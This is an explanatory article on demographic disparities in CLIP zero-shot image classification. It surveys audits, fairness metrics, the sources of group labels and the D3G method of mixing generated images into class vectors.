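# Correcting zero-shot image classifiers with AI-generated pictures of people from different demographic groups

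## How zero-shot classifiers work and why they can fail some groups

A zero-shot classifier sorts images into classes given only the names of the classes, with no labelled examples of the task. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Given a photograph and a list of occupations, CLIP picks an occupation, and it is correct more often for some groups of people than for others. In one recent audit, it recognised 37% of male doctors and 13% of female doctors. Such a difference between demographic groups on the same task is called a group disparity. One proposed remedy, *D3G* (2025), uses an image generator to produce pictures of each class across races, genders and ages, and mixes them into the classifier's representation of the class without further training. Whether this can work depends on what causes the disparity, and therefore on how CLIP gets from a class name to a decision.

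### How CLIP chooses a class

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder converts a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder converts a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, is a position in a shared space where pictures and phrases with similar content lie close together.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, trained the model on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text combinations, of which N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of the N correct pairs move closer together and those of the other N² − N combinations move apart, which is why the method is called contrastive training. The encoders learn about a word such as "doctor" from the pictures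 that happened to appear with it on the web, without being given a definition.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, the user writes each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, called the class vector. Averaging the embeddings of several phrasings usually gives a more stable class vector. The image encoder then embeds the photograph, and the classifier predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that embedding.

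A small difference in similarity can decide how CLIP labels a picture. To produce probabilities, CLIP divides each similarity by a constant T, exponentiates the results, and scales them to sum to one. If T is 0.01, about the value in OpenAI's released models, a photograph with similarity 0.25 to "nurse" and 0.23 to "doctor" is classified as a nurse with odds of e² to 1, or more than seven to one. CLIP compares every picture with the same "doctor" vector, so anything in a picture of a doctor that moves its embedding toward another class can change the label. If the person's apparent gender causes that shift, the result is accuracy that differs across demographic groups within the same class, which *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) defines as bias in zero-shot classification.

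### How a prompt becomes a picture

The image generators are diffusion models, and Stable Diffusion is the standard open example. Training gradually adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to remove it using the image's caption as a guide. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt influencing every step. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

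The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age, skin colour or setting, so the image generator fills in these details with patterns from its training data. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated 100 pictures for each of several thousand words for social roles and traits. They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in web images whose captions contained the same word. The share in the web images accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share in the generated pictures. Patterns from the training data can even override what is already in an image. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to edit real portraits into doctors and chief executives. At the default setting, the apparent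 gender changed in 45 of 100 edits of women's portraits and 12 of 100 edits of men's, as judged by CLIP, which is itself a zero-shot classifier and so an imperfect judge. A demographic prompt, such as "a photo of a Black doctor", names a group as well as a class. This leaves fewer details unspecified, but clothing, pose and setting still come from patterns in the training data.

### The first measurements

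In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) at Meta AI gave an early demonstration of disparities in zero-shot models. They tested CLIP and two systems that build on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. They asked whether a model recognises an object, such as a necktie, equally well in pictures of men and pictures of women.

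They took most of their images from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 human-annotated photographs, and sorted them by the words annotators had used for the people, such as "bride" or "groom". These are perceived group labels, assigned from appearance without input from the people pictured. After dropping mixed images and any object with fewer than 50 images per gender, they had 25,215 images and 408 objects. For each object, they computed average precision separately for pictures of men and pictures of women. This score is high when the model ranks images containing the object above images without it.

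All three models did better with one gender for many objects, and often it was the same gender for all three. On MS-COCO, a separate dataset, 20 objects for CLIP and 15 for Detic showed gaps of more than five points in the same direction as before. The mean over all objects shows little of this because gaps that favour men offset gaps that favour women, so the models appear to treat the two groups alike.

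Hall and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated detector reports neckties with 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. For many objects, the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy differed between pictures of men and pictures of women. This result covers only Detic and LSeg, because CLIP's similarity scores do not convert into probabilities when an image can contain several objects.

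Some of these gaps are not faults in the model. Visual Genome's annotators labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties, so a model that applies the usual meaning of "necktie" scores lower on pictures of women. Average precision also tends to rise with the share of images that contain the object, and requiring at least 50 images does not correct for this. The task also concerns objects near a person, so it does not show whether CLIP misjudges what the person is.

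### Newer audits

That last question has a more direct answer from FACET, a benchmark of photographs in which annotators recorded each person's occupation, perceived gender and apparent age. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, ran a CLIP model on 25,416 of these photographs, covering 42 occupations. It was right 64% of the time. After correction for multiple tests, its predictions differed significantly by gender in 19 occupations and by age in 7. The five with the largest gender differences were these:

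| True occupation | Men recognised | Women recognised | A frequent error for the group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 44.9% | 83.1% | doctor (20.1% of men) |
| Doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% | nurse (78.2% of women) |
| Labourer | 44.7% | 29.8% | farmer (22.1% of women) |
| Craftsman | 41.5% | 31.6% | seller (38.6% of women) |
| Ballplayer | 82.4% | 33.3% | tennis player (30.0% of women) |

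The model is less accurate for men than for women among nurses, so the disparity follows the stereotype of the job and does not always disadvantage women. The model also classifies doctors poorly in general. It labelled 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses, slightly more than it labelled correctly. The widest age gap was among guards, where accuracy was 89.3% for young people and 44.8% for older people, though the set included only 29 older guards.

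The 2026 audit used an older encoder, a 2022 CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) also used an older CLIP model, and tested how well it could tell men from women. With the full face visible, the model was right 92 to 96% of the time. With only the eye region visible, accuracy stayed above 95% for men under most prompts but often fell below 60% for women, which suggests that the model defaults to "man" when the picture holds little evidence.

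The evidence on newer encoders is thinner and less direct. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor from Google whose developers rebalanced the training data to weaken links between gender and occupation. The previous model matched random images with "men" over "women" about 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for the new model of the same size, where 50% would be even. Accuracy gaps by household income and world region, measured on photographs of everyday objects, barely changed, and the published fairness results do not include accuracy by gender or race. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result, with ten times more training data narrowing the accuracy gaps by income and region but not changing the association between gender and occupation. Stereotyped association and unequal accuracy can evidently change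 independently, so an improvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

Not every task shows a gap. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) left out CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits popular in fairness research, because they found that zero-shot CLIP showed no significant gender bias on it. They did find gaps on artificial images of workers in 177 occupations, and some occupations were far more skewed than others.

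### The suspected cause

The usual explanation for these failures is that CLIP learned each class mostly from pictures of certain groups. If most web images captioned "nurse" show women, the model learns to match a picture to "nurse" partly by whether the person looks like a woman.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, work out why contrastive training would have this effect. They treat an image embedding as a sum of parts, one from the object and one from its context, plus an interaction between the two. The training objective strengthens the link between a context and a class name in proportion to how often they occur together beyond chance, which they measure by pointwise mutual information:

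PMI(x, z) = log [ p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

Their derivation concerns objects and backgrounds, but it carries over to a woman who is a doctor if her apparent gender plays the part of the context. Write s(a, b) for the similarity between part a of the image embedding and class vector b. For a pairing that was rare in training, the interaction contributes little, and the margin in favour of the right answer is roughly

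[s(role, doctor) − s(role, nurse)] − [s(gender, nurse) − s(gender, doctor)]

The first bracket is the evidence for "doctor" from the stethoscope and the coat, and the second is how much gender shifts the prediction toward "nurse." When the second exceeds the first, the model labels her a nurse. In support of this, Peng and colleagues show that CLIP's accuracy gap between women and men on everyday objects correlates with how strongly each object co-occurs with each gender.

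The training data do have this skew. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public dataset behind several CLIP models. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. About 28% appeared White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, and the classifiers found no clear sign of race for more than half. Across more than 2,000 social categories, the gender balance of the images paired with a word predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender association with that word, depending on which pictures were used to test the association. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted bias better than any other design decision, while the architecture hardly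 mattered.

These are correlations, but there is also experimental evidence. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 150 models on data with and without the correlation between gender and occupation. Balancing the data weakened the models' association between the two, and the effect grew with the share of training spent on balanced data. The data are therefore a cause, but probably not the only one, since the researchers judged balancing "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream". One reason they suggest is that models can learn stereotypes indirectly. For example, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines are associated with men elsewhere in the data.

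Yasser and colleagues instead modified a model that was already trained. They identified 4 of the image encoder's 384 attention heads (small components that each add something to the embedding) as carrying gender information, and replaced each one's output with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied from photo to photo. Recognition of women doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, while that of men barely changed. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. Gender information in the embedding therefore causes some of the errors, but removing it shifts some of them to a neighbouring class.

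The claim that having few pictures of women doctors leads to more errors on them is still partly an inference. The DeepMind experiments measured association, not accuracy for each group, and the correlation with accuracy that Peng and colleagues found was for objects, not occupations. The case is weaker still for race. Girrbach and colleagues could not determine whether co-occurrence predicts racial bias, because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. The same mechanism seems likely to operate for race, but most of the evidence for it is about gender.

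The four heads at fault are in the image encoder, which processes the photograph, but *D3G* changes only the class vectors that the photograph is compared with. A better-placed vector for "doctor" might lie closer to pictures of women doctors, but the embeddings of those pictures would still contain the gender signal that pulls them toward "nurse".

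## What it means to reduce a group disparity

A new vector for "doctor" can improve some measures of fairness and worsen others. Researchers who study bias in CLIP use at least six measures, and several are for tasks other than recognising professions. A method can therefore do well in a published comparison while leaving women doctors as hard to recognise as before.

### Three tasks with one model

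People use CLIP's similarity scores in three ways. To recognise a profession, they compare a photo with the vector for each profession. To guess a person's apparent gender or race, they compare the photo with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", or with a list of race categories. To search, they take one phrase and rank a collection of photos by how well each matches it.

When a model classifies professions, fairness means that it is right equally often for every group. When the task is to identify the demographic group itself, a high score shows only that the model separates the groups well, not that it ignores group differences when it classifies professions. In image search, fairness depends on who appears among the top results. A model can return a balanced page of doctors even if it mislabels most women doctors when it classifies their photos one by one.

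OpenAI's tests of CLIP show that a model can perform well for every group on one task and still make harmful errors more often for one group on another. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP classified gender with more than 95% accuracy for every race category in a dataset of faces. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran the model on 10,000 photos from the same dataset, using a list of classes that combined race and gender categories with labels such as "animal" and "criminal". CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of the photos of Black people and to at most 7.6% of the photos of any other group. The results also depended on the list of classes. Adding the class "child" reduced the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a non-human or crime-related label from 29.5% to 14.7%.

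Making search results fairer also does not necessarily make classification fairer. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) balanced a search for ten doctors by taking the top five results for "a photo of a female doctor" and the top five for "a photo of a male doctor". This did very well on their measures of search fairness, but it changes neither the photo embeddings nor the vector for "doctor", so CLIP classifies each photo exactly as before. A comparison in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* gives weak evidence of the same separation. With one CLIP model, a method that uses learned prompts cut the disparity in recognising occupations by 6% but made search results 8% more skewed, though both changes are smaller than the reported standard deviations.

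### Accuracy, the gap and the worst-off group

Let Y be a person's true class, Ŷ the class that the model predicts, and A the person's group. A vertical bar restricts the calculation to the people described after it. The basic measures are then:

overall accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y)

accuracy for group a: acc(a) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = a)

accuracy gap = maxₐ acc(a) − minₐ acc(a)

worst-group accuracy = minₐ acc(a)

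Suppose a test set holds photos of 100 male and 100 female doctors, and someone changes the class vector for "doctor".

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Men recognised | 95 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Women recognised | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 87.5% | 89% |
| Accuracy gap | 15 points | 16 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 81% |

Accuracy has risen, but so has the disparity. Worst-group accuracy has risen too, so neither group is worse off, and someone who cares mainly about how many women the model misses might welcome the change. Reporting only the gap can also mislead, because the gap can shrink while accuracy falls. A model that recognises 80 men and 80 women has no gap, but only because it fails 15 more men than before. It is safest to publish the accuracy for each group, from which a reader can work out the other measures.

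Overall accuracy is even less informative when one group dominates the test set. If 80% of the photos show men, a change that raises accuracy by two points for men and lowers it by two for women still raises overall accuracy by 1.2 points. This matters for *D3G*, which reports only top-1 accuracy, the share of photos for which the model's first choice is right, on a test set that is about 80% male.

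The problem also appears in published results. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026), a paper on facial recognition, reports a baseline with 75% overall accuracy. The baseline's false positive rate ranged from 20% to 35% depending on race, and its false negative rate from 14% to 31%.

With many classes, the usual practice is to compute the gap separately for each one. For class k and group a, this uses recall, the share of people who belong to the class and whom the model recognises:

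Rₖ(a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = k, A = a)

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, define disparity as the difference in recall between two groups, and note that the fairness literature calls equal recall "equality of opportunity". They tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models on 52 classes of people, mostly occupations, sports and pastimes. Recall was 21.7 points higher for women among dancers and 16.4 points higher for men among gardeners. Among nurses it was 12.9 points higher for women, but Yasser and colleagues later found a gap of 38 points using a different CLIP model and 42 of the classes. A measured gap therefore applies to a particular model, set of photos and list of classes, not to CLIP in general.

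*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of photos can reverse how models rank on bias. It compared 29 CLIP models on how evenly each one matched pictures of different groups to the right captions. The model with the fourth-smallest gender bias over the whole dataset had the largest on pictures containing guitars. Likewise, a remedy that narrows the gap on one set of ten professions may not narrow it on another ten.

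Recall also doesn't account for false positives. In tests by Gustafson and colleagues, CLIP's recall was 17 points higher for female retailers than for male retailers, but it was also more likely to label women as retailers when they weren't. Part of the higher recall may therefore come from CLIP applying the label more readily to women. Equalised odds, a stricter standard, requires groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate.

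Averaging the gaps over all classes can cancel out opposite gaps, as happened in the tests by Hall and colleagues. Taking absolute values prevents this but makes random noise look like bias. With 50 people in each group and a true recall of 50% for both, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 8 points. Gustafson and colleagues compare two groups only where each has at least 50 examples, which limits the noise but doesn't remove it.

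### Prediction rates and the two meanings of ΔDP

Some tasks have no right answer to check against. No photo can settle whether someone is a "criminal" or an "innocent person", and many datasets of faces do not record professions. For these cases, Ali and colleagues ask that the model apply each label to every group at the same rate, a standard called demographic parity. The demographic parity difference for class k is

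DPDₖ = max over groups a, b of |P(Ŷ = k | A = a) − P(Ŷ = k | A = b)|

The formula doesn't include the true class Y, so the demographic parity difference can be large even when the gap in recall is zero. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, where 80 of the men and 20 of the women are doctors and the rest are nurses. A classifier that labels everyone correctly has equal recall for both groups but a demographic parity difference of 60 percentage points. Reducing that difference to zero would require mislabelling some people.

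A classifier can apply a label equally often to two groups and still be less accurate for one of them. Suppose a test set has pictures of 50 doctors and 50 nurses of each gender. The classifier labels 40 of the male doctors and 10 of the male nurses as doctors, along with 25 of the female doctors and 25 of the female nurses. The demographic parity difference is zero because 50 people in each group received the label, but recall is 80% for male doctors and 50% for female doctors.

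This distinction has become blurred in the research on CLIP. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, introduced a method called SFID, and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* introduced a rival called SPD. Both methods edit embeddings to remove demographic information, and both papers score the results on FACET with a quantity written ΔDP. For K classes and two groups, 0 and 1, the printed formula is the same in each:

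ΔDP = (1/K) Σₖ |P(Ŷ = k | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = k | A = 0)|

Jung and colleagues describe this as the gender disparity in recall for each class, but recall requires conditioning on Y = k, which the formula does not do. The SPD paper describes it as a disparity in prediction rates, which matches the formula. Going by these descriptions, the same symbol stands for equality of opportunity in the first paper and demographic parity in the second.

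The ΔDP scores in the SPD paper, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, are almost certainly gaps in recall, although its printed formula uses prediction rates. Within each group, the prediction rates for all classes add up to 1, so the absolute differences between two groups can add up to 2 at most. Averaged over FACET's 52 classes, the most the formula can give is 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. The paper reports between 11 and 12 points for uncorrected models, which the formula cannot produce but an average gap in recall easily can. If the scores are gaps in recall, they do bear on whether the model recognises professions equally well across groups. However, anyone who computed ΔDP for a new method from the printed formula would get a much smaller number and might mistake it for a large improvement.

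### Balance in search results

For image search, the most common measure is MaxSkew, which Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, took from research on ranking and applied to CLIP. The model ranks a collection of photos against a phrase, and the measure looks at the top k. If fₐ is group a's share of those results and tₐ is the share it ought to have, then

MaxSkew@k = maxₐ ln(fₐ / tₐ)

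A score of zero means that no group exceeds its target. Without correction, a widely used CLIP model scored 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race at k = 1,000, averaged over phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". These scores mean that, on average, the most over-represented gender appeared about 26% more often than its target, and the most over-represented race about 73% more often.

Papers differ on what share of the results each group should have. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) and *They're All Doctors* (2024) set equal shares for all groups, while Ramos and colleagues use each group's share of the collection being searched. If 70 of the top 100 results are men and the collection is also 70% male, MaxSkew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 with equal targets and zero with targets based on the collection. The SPD paper adds an absolute value so that under-representation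 also counts. With equal targets, the women's share then raises MaxSkew to |ln(0.3/0.5)| = 0.51.

Mathematics does not determine which of these targets to use, and Berg and colleagues call the choice normative. They accept that some searches, such as one for nineteenth-century dockworkers, should return a demographically skewed set of images. Ali and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose. Someone choosing pictures of scientists for recruitment material may want an even mix of groups regardless of the mix in the collection, while a decision about an individual should not depend on that person's group. Ali and colleagues conclude that no model can satisfy all the measures at once.

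A useless model can also have a low MaxSkew. If a model gave every photo the same score, it would return people at random whatever the search, so the results would have little skew. Studies therefore also report a measure of usefulness, often accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of mostly everyday objects and animals. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) combines the two in a single score, the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e raised to the power −MaxSkew. A method can score well on both measures without being tested on whether it recognises women doctors.

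### Where the group labels come from

All of these measures except overall accuracy require a group label for each person, and photographs seldom come with one. Most studies rely on perceived group labels, which human annotators supplied in FACET and the FairFace classifier supplies in many other studies.

For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues trained annotators in six countries, including Kenya and Taiwan, to label about 50,000 people in 32,000 photos. The annotators recorded whether each person had more stereotypically male or female attributes or fell outside that binary, and whether they looked under 25, between 25 and 65, or over 65. For skin tone, three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring shades on a ten-point scale, because lighting and the annotator's own skin colour affect the judgement. FACET has no race labels, and Gustafson and colleagues warn against using skin tone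 in their place. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a model does worse on darker skin, but not whether it does worse for Latino or East Asian people.

Human labels can be missing as well as wrong. Annotators could not determine gender presentation for 11% of people, age for 21% or skin tone for 37%. Comparisons between groups leave these people out, so they describe only people whose group is easy to perceive. Annotators also judged occupation by eye, and could add a second label when, for example, someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse. If they labeled women in scrubs as nurses more readily than men in scrubs, the labels would contain the same stereotype as the model, and the measured gap would be too small.

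Once trained, the FairFace classifier labels faces without human annotators. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 photos of faces for *FairFace*, mostly from Flickr, in seven race groups of roughly equal size. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age of each face. The researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed, then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the label. The classifier therefore predicts how crowd workers would label a face, not how the person identifies.

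Balanced training data did not make it equally accurate for every race. On photos from Twitter, news media and protests, its agreement with new crowd labels was as follows:

| Crowd workers' label | Classifier agrees |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

The software was much more accurate on gender, at 95.7% overall and above 90% for every race group, but it chose the right age band only 53.6% of the time. An outside check in *Fairness is in the details* (2025) found 97% accuracy for gender on portraits of celebrities, but also that the software sometimes detects a face in the background. Agreement on race rises to 88.3% when East and Southeast Asian count as one group. The version with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian) merges more groups, but it has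 no label for Latino or Middle Eastern people and has to place them in one of those four.

Errors in the group labels distort the measured disparity even when the profession classifier stays the same. If two groups of equal size have true accuracies of 95% and 80%, and the labels place a random 10% of each group in the other, the measured accuracies are 93.5% and 81.5%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. If 30% are misplaced, it shrinks to 6. Real errors are unlikely to be random, so they can also widen the gap. For example, if the software labels a woman pilot as a man, and CLIP classifies her as a pilot partly because it treats her appearance as masculine, a correct prediction for a woman is counted as one for a man.

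Self-declared labels avoid the guesswork, but they record declared race, which can differ from the race a stranger would perceive without either being a mistake. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a face recognition benchmark built from videos of Brazilian politicians, uses the race each politician declared. It cautions that electoral quotas and rules on public funding may influence those declarations.

Generated pictures don't show real people who could state their own race or gender, so researchers often treat the group named in the prompt as the true label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested the FairFace classifier this way on 1,832 faces from two recent image generators and found 95 to 96% accuracy for race and more than 99% for gender. However, the test covered only four race groups and left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories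 because classifiers confuse them with others. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) merges Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces into "Others" for a similar reason. The high accuracy could also mean that the generators draw faces unusually typical of the named group, which would make them easier to label than photographs of real people.

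## How generated images are blended into a class vector

A class vector can combine text and image embeddings, because CLIP places both in the same space. For example, the embedding of a picture of a doctor can represent the class alongside the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a doctor". Researchers first used generated pictures this way to improve accuracy on subjects such as birds, textures and satellite photos, and *D3G* later applied the idea to people.

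### Support sets made from class names

Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta (2022) designed *SuS-X* to improve CLIP for users who have the names of the classes but no photos of them, and who do not want to retrain the model. The method builds a support set, a small collection of images that represents each class. These images are either generated with Stable Diffusion or retrieved from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, by finding the real images that best match the class name. For generation, they used class descriptions written by the language model GPT-3 as prompts, which gave more varied pictures than a prompt like "a photo of a dog".

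Each support image then votes for its own class. The voting rule comes from an earlier method called TIP-Adapter. If x is the embedding of the photo and zᵢ the embedding of support image i, both scaled to length 1, the vote has strength

Aᵢ = exp(−β(1 − x · zᵢ))

The constant β controls how quickly a support image's weight falls as its similarity to the photo decreases. With β = 10, a support image with similarity 0.9 has about seven times the weight of one with similarity 0.7.

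Udandarao and colleagues doubted that the similarity between two pictures was reliable, since CLIP's training compares pictures with texts and never with other pictures. They therefore added a second vote, TIP-X, that goes through text. It compares the photo with every class name and converts the results into probabilities, such as 60% doctor, 30% nurse and 10% chef. It does the same for each support image, and measures how much the two lists differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

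KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. TIP-X reverses its sign and rescales it to the range of the first vote, so that support images with similar lists count most. Calling this second vote Bᵢ, and the text embedding of the class t_c, the final score for class c is

score(c) = x · t_c + α Σ Aᵢ + γ Σ Bᵢ

Both sums cover the support images of class c, and α and γ set the influence of each kind of vote.

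Average accuracy on 19 datasets rose by 4.60 points over zero-shot CLIP, but most of the gain came from better text:

| What the classifier used | Average accuracy | Gain over zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 52.27% | – |
| Standard prompts and generated images | 53.69% | 1.42 |
| Standard prompts and retrieved images | 54.20% | 1.93 |
| GPT-3 descriptions added to the prompts, no images | 55.76% | 3.49 |
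| GPT-3 descriptions and generated images | 56.73% | 4.46 |
| GPT-3 descriptions and retrieved images | 56.87% | 4.60 |

Once the text was good, generated images added about one percentage point of accuracy on average, but the gain varied widely between datasets. They raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.6% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos, but added only 0.2 points on ImageNet. Larger support sets improved accuracy on textures and reduced it on flowers, which Udandarao and colleagues attribute to differences between the support images and the test photos. They also tuned the method's settings on labelled photos from each dataset, so the results depend on slightly more than class names.

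The 19 datasets cover objects, scenes, birds, aircraft and, in one case, human actions. None of them tests demographic fairness, so a method that adds a point of accuracy on them could help all groups of people equally, or only those CLIP already recognises well.

### The gap between text and images

The doubt about comparing pictures with pictures arose partly because CLIP places image embeddings and text embeddings in two separate regions, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap*. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart for a set of captioned photos. As a result, a photo of a doctor is often more similar to an unrelated photo than to the words "a photo of a doctor". The separation does no harm in ordinary zero-shot classification, which compares each photo only with texts.

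Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. An untrained network's outputs already fall in a narrow cone, and CLIP's two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training then keeps them apart. When the researchers nearly removed the starting gap before training a model, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. With an ordinary start, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap still appeared in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes.

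Researchers dispute whether the gap makes picture-to-picture similarity unreliable. Udandarao and colleagues reasoned that two pictures can be equally far from a text and still be either close together or far apart, so training on text leaves their similarity partly to chance. In *Cross the Gap* (2025), Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues tested this with dog and cat photos that CLIP had classified correctly from text. When they used each dog photo to search the whole set, some cats ranked above some dogs, which they took as evidence of misalignment.

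Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject both arguments. A picture's similarity to one text doesn't determine its position, but its similarities to enough different texts do, much as distances to several landmarks determine a point on a map. They also repeated the dogs-and-cats search with DINO, a family of models trained on images without text. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100, and the two DINO models scored 81.8 and 84.3. Since the models trained without text did worse, training on text can't be the reason for CLIP's imperfect results.

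Their explanation is that pictures can have more in common than their class. A dog and a cat may be lying on the same sofa, and the classifier can't determine from a single example whether the animal or the sofa matters. CLIP distinguished dogs from cats with 84.2% accuracy when given one example picture per class, and 99.7% when given 16. The same problem applies to *D3G*, because a photo of a woman doctor resembles a generated picture of a woman nurse in that both show women. Varying gender within each profession in the support set is one way to indicate that gender doesn't distinguish doctors from nurses.

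*D3G* gives a different reason for mixing pictures into the class vector, which is to "bridge the semantic gap between text and images". But moving text and image embeddings closer together doesn't reliably improve classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted CLIP's text and image embeddings toward each other on ten datasets. As the gap shrank, accuracy rose slightly and then fell. The shift raised the scores of some classes more than others, and predictions became concentrated in those classes. Methods that narrowed the gap by retraining the model kept or improved accuracy. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports flat or lower accuracy after three training-free corrections to CLIP ViT-L/14, the version that *D3G* uses.

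A smaller gap does not necessarily make CLIP fairer either. Liang and colleagues widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 and had CLIP classify face photos using a list of classes that included crime-related and non-human labels. The share given an offensive label fell slightly in all seven race groups, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for White people and from 1.1% to 1.0% for Black people, and overall accuracy barely changed. If adding pictures to a class vector makes CLIP fairer, it must be because of what the pictures show.

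### The D3G algorithm

Hickmon (2024), in *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Washington, introduced D3G as an extension of an earlier method for flowers, textures, satellite scenes and aircraft. The version published in 2025 works as follows:

1. For each class, fill in a template to produce one or more prompts, most of which also name a demographic group.
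2. Give each prompt to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. Standard D3G generates one image per prompt, and "average image" D3G generates five.
3. Embed the images with CLIP ViT-L/14 and average the embeddings for each class, which gives m_c.
4. Combine this average with the text embedding t_c, using a text weight w between 0 and 1:

   v_c = w t_c + (1 − w) m_c

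5. Classify each photo as ordinary CLIP does, with v_c in place of the text embedding.

*D3G* tests five sets of prompts for professions. The image counts below assume one prompt for every category that the paper lists.

| Prompt set | Example | Images per class, standard | Images per class, "average image" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession only | A photo of a doctor | 1 | 5 |
| Gender | A photo of a male doctor | 2 | 10 |
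| Four races | A photo of a white doctor | 4 | 20 |
| Seven races | A photo of a white doctor | 7 | 35 |
| Age | A photo of a 30-39 year old doctor | 9 | 45 |

The templates vary one characteristic at a time, so no prompt describes, for example, a Black female doctor. The race prompts don't specify gender, and all seven generated images may show men. The age bands start at 0–2, so some age prompts, taken literally, describe implausible scenes such as a toddler working as a judge. The wording also affects the text part of the class vector, since CLIP's accuracy without any images differs between prompt sets. A comparison between the race and gender versions of D3G therefore reflects differences in wording as well as in images.

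To set w, *D3G* tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the best. Finding the best value requires labeled photos, which a user with only class names would not have. *D3G* states that the method falls back on ordinary CLIP if the generated images are useless, but this happens only if someone notices that they are useless, which also requires labeled photos, and sets w to 1.

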